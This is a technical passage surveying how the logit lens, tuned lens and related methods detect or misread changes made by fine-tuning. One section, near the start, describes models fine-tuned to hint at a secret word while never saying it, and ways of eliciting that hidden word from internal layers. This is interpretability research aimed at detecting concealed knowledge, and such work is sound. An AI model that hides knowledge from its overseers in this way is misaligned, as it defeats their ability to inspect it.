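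To separate several subjects, Kocher and colleagues use non-negative matrix factorisation. They put the largest logit increases into a table M, with one row per context and one column per token, and approximate it as

M ≈ WH

where no entry of W or H is negative. Each row of H is a topic, made up of tokens that tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each topic in each context. They tested this on a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments. One of the five topics consisted of baking words and another mostly of words related to code. The other three reflected form more than content: pieces of words in capitals, which came from document headings, lower-case word endings, and words with the same spacing and capitalisation. "Cake" was among the top ten tokens in at least four of the topics, so the separation was incomplete.

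Broader training can also leave a recognisable mark in the logits. Kocher and colleagues compared a Llama model with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's written step-by-step reasoning. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay". These words reflect a style rather than a subject, so an investigator looking only for a subject might dismiss them. What the judge was looking for may therefore partly explain the absence of relevant words in the chat comparison.

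### Looking for a word the model won't say

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained the word-guessing models to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). The final output may therefore be the wrong place to look for the word, but a model presumably has to represent it somewhere to give good hints. They applied the logit lens to the fine-tuned model's residual stream while it was giving hints, with no base model for comparison, and found that the secret word often had a high probability in the middle and later layers.

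Cywiński and colleagues turned this into a search method by reading layer 32, where the word appeared often, and discarding every token that the model had written. They also used a sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer. In the "smile" model, an autoencoder feature that corresponds to smiling was strongly active at several tokens of an answer that never used the word.

Diff Mining's result for "smile" was less direct. Its top 20 tokens included "photographers", "selfies" and "emojis", but not the word itself. Kocher and colleagues point out that training makes the model suppress its secret word. If later layers do this, a reading from an earlier layer can reveal the word even when the final logits show only related ones. But the two experiments used different text. Kocher and colleagues ran the model on web pages, which had no particular connection to the secret word, while Cywiński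 and colleagues ran it on the game itself.

A language model that has never learned the game's secret word may still represent it, because a good hint points to the answer. Running the base model on the same hints and subtracting its lens scores from the fine-tuned model's would show how much of the signal comes from fine-tuning. An investigator who doesn't know the word also can't check which layer reveals it most often. One solution is to choose the layer using models whose words are known, then use that layer on new models.

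A failed search means little unless the model has learned its word. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), a follow-up study, checked whether each model had done so by asking it to think of a word and give an obvious hint. GPT-4 rated how clearly each of 1,000 hints pointed to the intended word, on a scale from 0 to 100. For comparison, the study also gave the base version of Gemma 2 9B the word in the prompt and asked it for hints in the same way.

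## When does the logit lens misread a fine-tuned model?

The logit lens can show a change in prediction that did not occur, because fine-tuning has altered the coordinates or norm of the residual stream. It can also miss a real change that acts through later layers or favours no particular token. Most of these errors can be corrected, but some corrections that work for a single model cause new problems in a comparison of two.

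### Layers with their own coordinates

The unembedding matrix is fitted to the residual stream after the last layer. Using it at layer 10 assumes that layer 10 represents "tea" with the same direction as the last layer. Training doesn't require this, since later layers can convert one direction into another. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* calls this mismatch representational drift. It compared how the stream's entries vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B, an open model, and these patterns were less alike the further apart the layers were.

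The lens also leaves out everything the remaining layers would add. If those layers add much the same vector on every text, the lens is always missing something the output depends on. The resulting errors can be large. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens's average probabilities differed from the model's final ones by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. A divergence of 4 bits means the lens typically gives the tokens the model favours a sixteenth of the probability the model gives them. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by only 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top token was often the input token, so comparing BLOOM with a fine-tuned version at those layers would mostly show tokens from the prompt.

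### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which the same study introduced as a remedy, adds a learned translation for each layer:

TunedLens(x_l) = LogitLens(A_l x_l + c_l)

The square matrix A_l converts layer l's coordinates into those of the last layer, and the vector c_l stands in for the average of what the remaining layers add. Together they form an affine map, meaning a matrix multiplication plus a constant. Training keeps the model's own weights frozen and minimises the average over many texts of

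KL(p_final ‖ p_lens)

where p_final is the model's final distribution over next tokens and p_lens is the lens's. It starts from the plain logit lens, with A_l as the identity and c_l as zero, and takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

Because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's own prediction and not the true next word, its training doesn't reward learning facts that the model hasn't learned. The lens can still reproduce some of the later layers' computation. Suppose layer 10 represents "capital" and "France", and later layers reliably turn this into "Paris". If that step is close to linear, A_l can learn it, and the tuned lens will show "Paris" before the model has computed the answer. The study also found, by removing directions from the stream, that those that matter most to the lens tended to matter disproportionately to the model's output too. This shows that the lens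 uses information the model uses, but not at which layer the model turns it into a prediction.

### One lens or two?

Researchers comparing two models can train a tuned lens on the base model and apply it to both, or train a separate lens for each. Either choice can mislead:

| What fine-tuning changed | Base model's lens on both models | Separate lenses |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 10 uses new coordinates, and later layers have adapted | Shows a false change | Show no change |
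| Layer 10 adds a constant vector towards "cake", which later layers cancel | Shows the vector | Can absorb the vector |
| Only later layers changed, and they now favour "Sorry" | Shows no change at layer 10 | Can show "Sorry" at layer 10 |

The last row follows from the training loss, because a separate lens for the fine-tuned model is trained to match that model's final predictions. If the model now begins many answers with "Sorry", c_l can learn to raise that word's logit even though the residual stream at layer 10 is unchanged.

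"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" trained one lens on LLaMA 13B and another on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. Both lenses were trained on RedPajama, an open imitation of LLaMA's training data. The paper then applied the translations from LLaMA's lens to Vicuna, together with Vicuna's own unembedding matrix. On RedPajama, this transferred lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than the lens trained on Vicuna. On a set of conversations with an assistant, the two lenses did not differ significantly. The paper concludes that fine-tuning has a minimal effect on the representations the lens uses.

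That conclusion is too strong for a close comparison of models. A token covers roughly four bytes of English, so 0.3 bits per byte is more than one bit per token, which is a lot. The tie on conversations is also less reassuring than it seems, because neither lens was trained on conversations, so the Vicuna lens no longer had the advantage of familiar text. Both results are also averages over all tokens, so a fine-tune that affected only a few words would barely change them.

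Within Pythia 12B, the less alike two layers' covariance matrices were, the worse a translation trained for one layer worked on the other (a rank correlation of −0.78). Comparing the covariance of two models' residual streams at the same layer, on the same text, might therefore help show whether they can share a lens, and it takes little compute. Nobody seems to have tested whether this comparison predicts how well a lens transfers between models.

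A more direct remedy is to apply each lens to both models. Suppose the log odds of "Sorry" against "Sure" at layer 10 are as follows:

| | Base model's stream | Fine-tuned model's stream |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's lens | 0.2 | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuned model's lens | 0.9 | 2.0 |

Reading each model with its own lens would give a change of 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8. But with the lens held fixed, the change in the stream accounts for only 1.1 or 1.2, so at least a third of the apparent change comes from the lens. If the two rows gave very different answers, neither lens would be reliable at that layer. Both lenses should be trained on the same text, and all four readings should use the same unembedding matrix, because changing the matrix would alone shift the readings.

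The choice of lens doesn't always matter. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, studied whether open models can help explain closed ones. They removed one sentence at a time from true-or-false reading questions, recorded how the log odds of "true" against "false" changed, and correlated those changes between models. Replacing the logit lens with a tuned lens made little difference at any depth. They call this check exploratory because it used 100 prompts and one random seed. Their measure also misses some differences between lenses, since using changes in log odds cancels any constant bias, and correlation ignores constant offsets and changes of scale. This is a reason to prefer changes in a logit difference over lists of top tokens when the lens is doubtful.

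### What early layers seem to promote

In the first layers, the logit lens and the tuned lens can give opposite results for the same residual stream. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) sorted each layer's top token by how common it is in Wikipedia in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*. With the logit lens, most of the top tokens in early layers were outside the 1,000 most common. With the tuned lens, more than 75% of the first-layer top tokens in Pythia-6.9B were among the ten most common, compared with about 33% of the model's final predictions.

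Gupta and colleagues think the logit lens shows rare tokens because it fails to decode early layers, while the tuned lens shows common ones because the model itself begins with a guess based on word frequency. As evidence, they show that the tuned lens gives each token about the same average probability as the final layer does. But the tuned lens's training loss rewards this match. Even if the stream held no useful information, the lens would do best by always giving the average final distribution, and c_l alone could produce something close to it. Their second test is more persuasive. They retrained the lens after cutting the influence of "the" on the loss by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most frequent top token in early layers.

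The logit lens and the tuned lens can both show differences between two models' early layers that have little to do with what those layers learned. With the logit lens, a small shift in an early layer can replace one unlikely token with another. If each model has its own tuned lens, a difference may only reflect how often each model outputs a word.

Activation patching can test at which layer a lens reading starts to affect the model's answer. Gupta and colleagues gave a model a multiple-choice question with options A to D, and replaced the residual stream at the answer position with one from a question about whether a review was positive or negative. The model still answered with a letter when they replaced the stream in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they replaced it in a later one. In GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 2 7B, this switch came at about the layer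 where the tuned lens first ranked all of a task's options at the top. The two layers didn't match in Llama 3 8B, because its middle layers also ranked "neutral" highly, which wasn't an option. The same test works between a base model and its fine-tuned version. If the lens shows a new preference at layer 10 of the fine-tuned model, copying that layer's stream into the base model should shift the base model's answer toward the same preference.

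### A change in the divisor

Normalisation can create an apparent change even when the lens suits the layer. Suppose a neuron's contribution adds 2 to the score of "Sorry" before normalisation in both models, but the divisor r is 4 in the base model and 5 in the fine-tuned one. The contribution counts for 0.5 in the base model and only 0.4 in the fine-tuned model, although the neuron is doing exactly the same thing. If S is the score before division, one can separate the two causes:

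S_ft/r_ft − S_base/r_base = (S_ft − S_base)/r_base + S_ft(1/r_ft − 1/r_base)

The first term on the right is the change in the score, and the second is the change in the divisor. In the example, the first is zero and the second is 2 × (0.20 − 0.25) = −0.1.

At the last layer, the model itself divides by r, so a change in r does affect the output, but it would be a mistake to attribute that effect to the neuron. At earlier layers, only the lens performs this division, so a change in r need not affect what the model will predict.

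Chlenski and colleagues use the same split at the final layer. When they deleted sentences from a prompt, the divisor's effect was between 6.0% and 16.2% of the direct effect, depending on the model, and it worked against the direct effect in about half of cases. But if fine-tuning adds a constant vector to the stream, as narrow fine-tuning often does, r may change in the same direction on most texts, and then the errors won't average out. A few very large entries in the stream can also dominate r, so models that have them need particular care. In Pythia 12B, for example, two entries that layer 4 introduces vary far more than the rest.

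A change in the divisor is recognisable because, apart from any constant bias in the output stage, it scales all the gaps between logits by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same while the probabilities become flatter or sharper. When the divisor r rises from 4 to 5, a gap of 5 between two logits shrinks to 4, and the odds between those tokens fall from 148 to 55.

### Changes that act through later layers

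A vector can matter to the output without pointing towards any word. Suppose fine-tuning makes layer 12 add a vector c to the stream, and c has a dot product of zero with the unembedding row of a swear word. The logit lens will show no change in that word at layer 12. But suppose a neuron in layer 20, with key vector k and value vector v, promotes the word, and c makes that neuron less active. Ignoring normalisation, and for an MLP without gates, the change in the word's logit is roughly

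σ′ × (k · c) × (u_w · v)

where σ′ is the slope of the activation function at the neuron's current input. If the slope is 1, k · c is −2 and u_w · v is 0.8, the logit falls by 1.6. The lens shows this only from layer 20 onwards. At layer 12, it ranks tokens by whatever small dot products c happens to have with them, so a vector with a specific job can look like nonsense. The offset that Lee and colleagues describe in GPT-2 would act in this way wherever it turns toxic neurons off.

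As the formula suggests, one remedy is to multiply c by the key vectors of later neurons instead of the unembedding matrix. The neurons with the largest positive or negative results are those whose inputs are most affected by c, and their value vectors may be readable. This method covers only paths through a single later neuron, so it can miss effects that pass through attention or several MLP layers.

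The logit lens can also misread a vector that holds information on its way to another position in the text. In the Eiffel Tower example from Lincroft and colleagues, the lens ranks "France" first and "Paris" only third at the word "Tower" in layer 20, yet patching that one vector into a prompt about the Colosseum is enough to make the model answer "Paris".

Layer-by-layer results from Chlenski and colleagues show that such effects can stay hidden from the lens for many layers. Deleting a sentence from the input changed the residual stream within the first tenth of the layers, and the size of the change then stayed roughly constant. The part that affected the lens's choice between "true" and "false" was small for the first half of the layers and grew by a factor of 10 to 100 in the last 30%. This experiment changed the input rather than the weights, but the same problem would arise in a fine-tuned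 model whose early layers had changed.

*Weight Patching* replaced the weights of individual neurons in a base Llama model with those from the instruction-tuned version. In a task that required answers in capital letters, patching a set of early neurons recovered much of the behaviour, but their vocabulary projections were abstract. Later neurons that also restored the behaviour had more readable projections. Someone choosing neurons by their top tokens would therefore find those that carry out the instruction and miss those that help the model recognise it. Coordinates that drift between layers could also make the early projections hard to read, so abstract projections alone don't prove that the early neurons act indirectly. No single early neuron accounted for the behaviour, but disabling a fairly small set of them made it collapse abruptly.

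The same study tested which of a neuron's vectors account for the change by selecting neurons using one type of vector at a time. Using only the value vectors reproduced the full selection much less closely than using only the gate vectors or only the key vectors. Instruction tuning seems to have had more effect on when these neurons respond than on what they write, and projecting a value vector can't show when a neuron responds.

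The Jacobian lens is a newer method that measures effects on the output instead of similarity to the unembedding rows. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives, each giving the change in one output for a small change in one input. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which argues that a privileged set of a model's representations is available for report and deliberate reasoning. According to *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026), the lens measures each activation's causal effect on eventual outputs, averaged over many contexts.

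A measure of this kind can include effects that pass through later layers, so it could detect a vector like c. But averaging can hide rare or opposing effects, as it does with activation differences. Two models being compared would also have different Jacobians, so researchers would again have to choose between using one lens for both models and using a separate lens for each. Patchscope also passes a vector through the later layers, but on an artificial prompt.

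### Behaviour without a characteristic token

*Weight Patching* also used task vectors, each of which represents a whole instruction. It made each vector by running the instruction-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction, then averaging the difference between the residual streams at one position. The six instructions came from IFEval, a test with formatting rules that a program can check, and included avoiding commas, adding a title and writing in capitals. Adding these vectors to the base version of Llama-3.2-3B closed part of the performance gap between the two models, especially in the middle and later layers.

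The vectors therefore affected behaviour, but their vocabulary projections were hard to read. The projections for explicitly structural tasks contained some recognisable formatting cues, while the rest were diffuse lists. The sample was also favourable, because the study left out the other IFEval tasks, whose vectors were too weak.

The logit lens can misread a fine-tuned model partly because it shows only a prediction for the next token. An instruction to avoid commas makes no difference until a comma is likely, and there it would show up as a low score for the comma, at the bottom of the list. An instruction to write in capitals affects almost every word but favours none in particular. Lincroft and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in a workshop where 13 philosophy students tried the logit lens. One student wanted to study rhyme, but the first prompt produced a more common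 word that didn't rhyme, so the student had to rewrite the prompt to get the intended contrast. The researchers conclude that the lens works best when a prompt has a single predictable continuation.

When a behaviour favours a class of tokens, one can measure the whole class:

log Σ p_t (over tokens that fit) − log Σ p_t (over tokens that don't)

Chlenski and colleagues use this formula to combine nine variants of "true" and nine of "false", which differ in capitalisation and in whether they start with a space or underscore. For the instruction about capitals, the two classes could be tokens in capitals and their lower-case equivalents. For commas, they could be the comma and all other tokens, compared at places where the base model tends to write a comma.

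Other behaviours, such as dividing an answer into sections, depend on the structure of a whole text. *Weight Patching* measures these without choosing any words, using the cosine similarity between the model's residual stream and the task vector, and the KL divergence between the model's next-token distribution and that of the instruction-tuned model. These measures can show that a component helps restore the behaviour, but not what the component represents.

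### Attention heads write too

An analysis of MLP neurons leaves out everything that attention adds to the stream. Apart from constant terms, an attention head adds

Σ_n α_n W x_n

where x_n is the normalised stream at position n, α_n is the attention weight on that position, and W is a fixed matrix. Fine-tuning can therefore change what a head promotes without changing W, by making the head attend to different words. Suppose W turns the stream at the word "Paris" into a vector that adds 5 to the logit of "Paris". If the attention weight on that word rises from 0.3 to 0.8, the head's contribution to the logit rises from 1.5 to 4.0. The lens curve will show a step at that layer, but no MLP value vector or coefficient there will explain it.

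The attention weight has the same role here as a neuron's coefficient, so the change in a head's contribution splits the same way, into a part from the weight, a part from the vector and a joint part. It makes sense to calculate the attention and MLP shares of each step in the lens curve before looking for individual neurons.

In *Weight Patching*, the heads that mattered most to following instructions attended substantially more to the instruction than the same heads did in the base model. In the capital-letters task, disabling a few heads before the layer of the task vector sharply reduced performance, but restoring those heads alone in the base model recovered little performance. *Weight Patching* infers that the heads gather and pass on information from earlier neurons. To test this, the study traced which neurons supply the 20 most important heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, an average of 35%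 of these neurons were also among those it had selected directly. Some of this overlap arises because both calculations favour neurons whose weights changed a lot. The result is still consistent with a chain in which early neurons affect heads and heads affect later neurons, so a large change in a late neuron's coefficient may begin in an attention head.

### Different model families

A logit-lens pattern found in one family of models may not hold in another. DoLa, a method for making answers more factual, uses the logit lens at each step to find the earlier layer whose token distribution differs most from the final one. It then favours tokens whose probability has grown most since that layer. The idea is that factual knowledge enters the prediction in later layers.

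*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models, including DoLa on ten models from seven families. The table shows two of the measures used. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored by the share of probability on correct answers. FACTOR measures how often a model gives a true continuation of a news text a higher probability than false ones.

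| Model | TruthfulQA, normal | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, normal | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 0.41 | 0.52 | 58% | 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.37 | 0.52 | 51% | 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.43 | 0.44 | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.49 | 0.49 | 76% | 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 76% | 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.40 | 0.40 | 67% | 67% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 69% | 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.54 | 0.54 | 83% | 82% |
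| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 0.56 | 85% | 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.63 | 0.46 | 82% | 82% |

Only Llama 1, the family on which DoLa's developers had reported results, improved clearly on both tests. Results for the other models were weak even though Da Silva and colleagues report each model's best settings. In their plots, the lens probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stayed low through the early layers and then rose at the same layer, so subtracting an early layer did little to separate them. The lens may have been accurate here, but the assumption that right answers emerge gradually and wrong ones don't failed.

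It is therefore worth measuring how far each model's lens readings are from its final predictions before comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version. In five instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, Chlenski and colleagues found that the logit lens came within 0.1 nats (about 0.14 bits) of the final distribution only in the last one to three layers. At earlier layers, a difference between two models' readings may be much smaller than the lens's error for either model.
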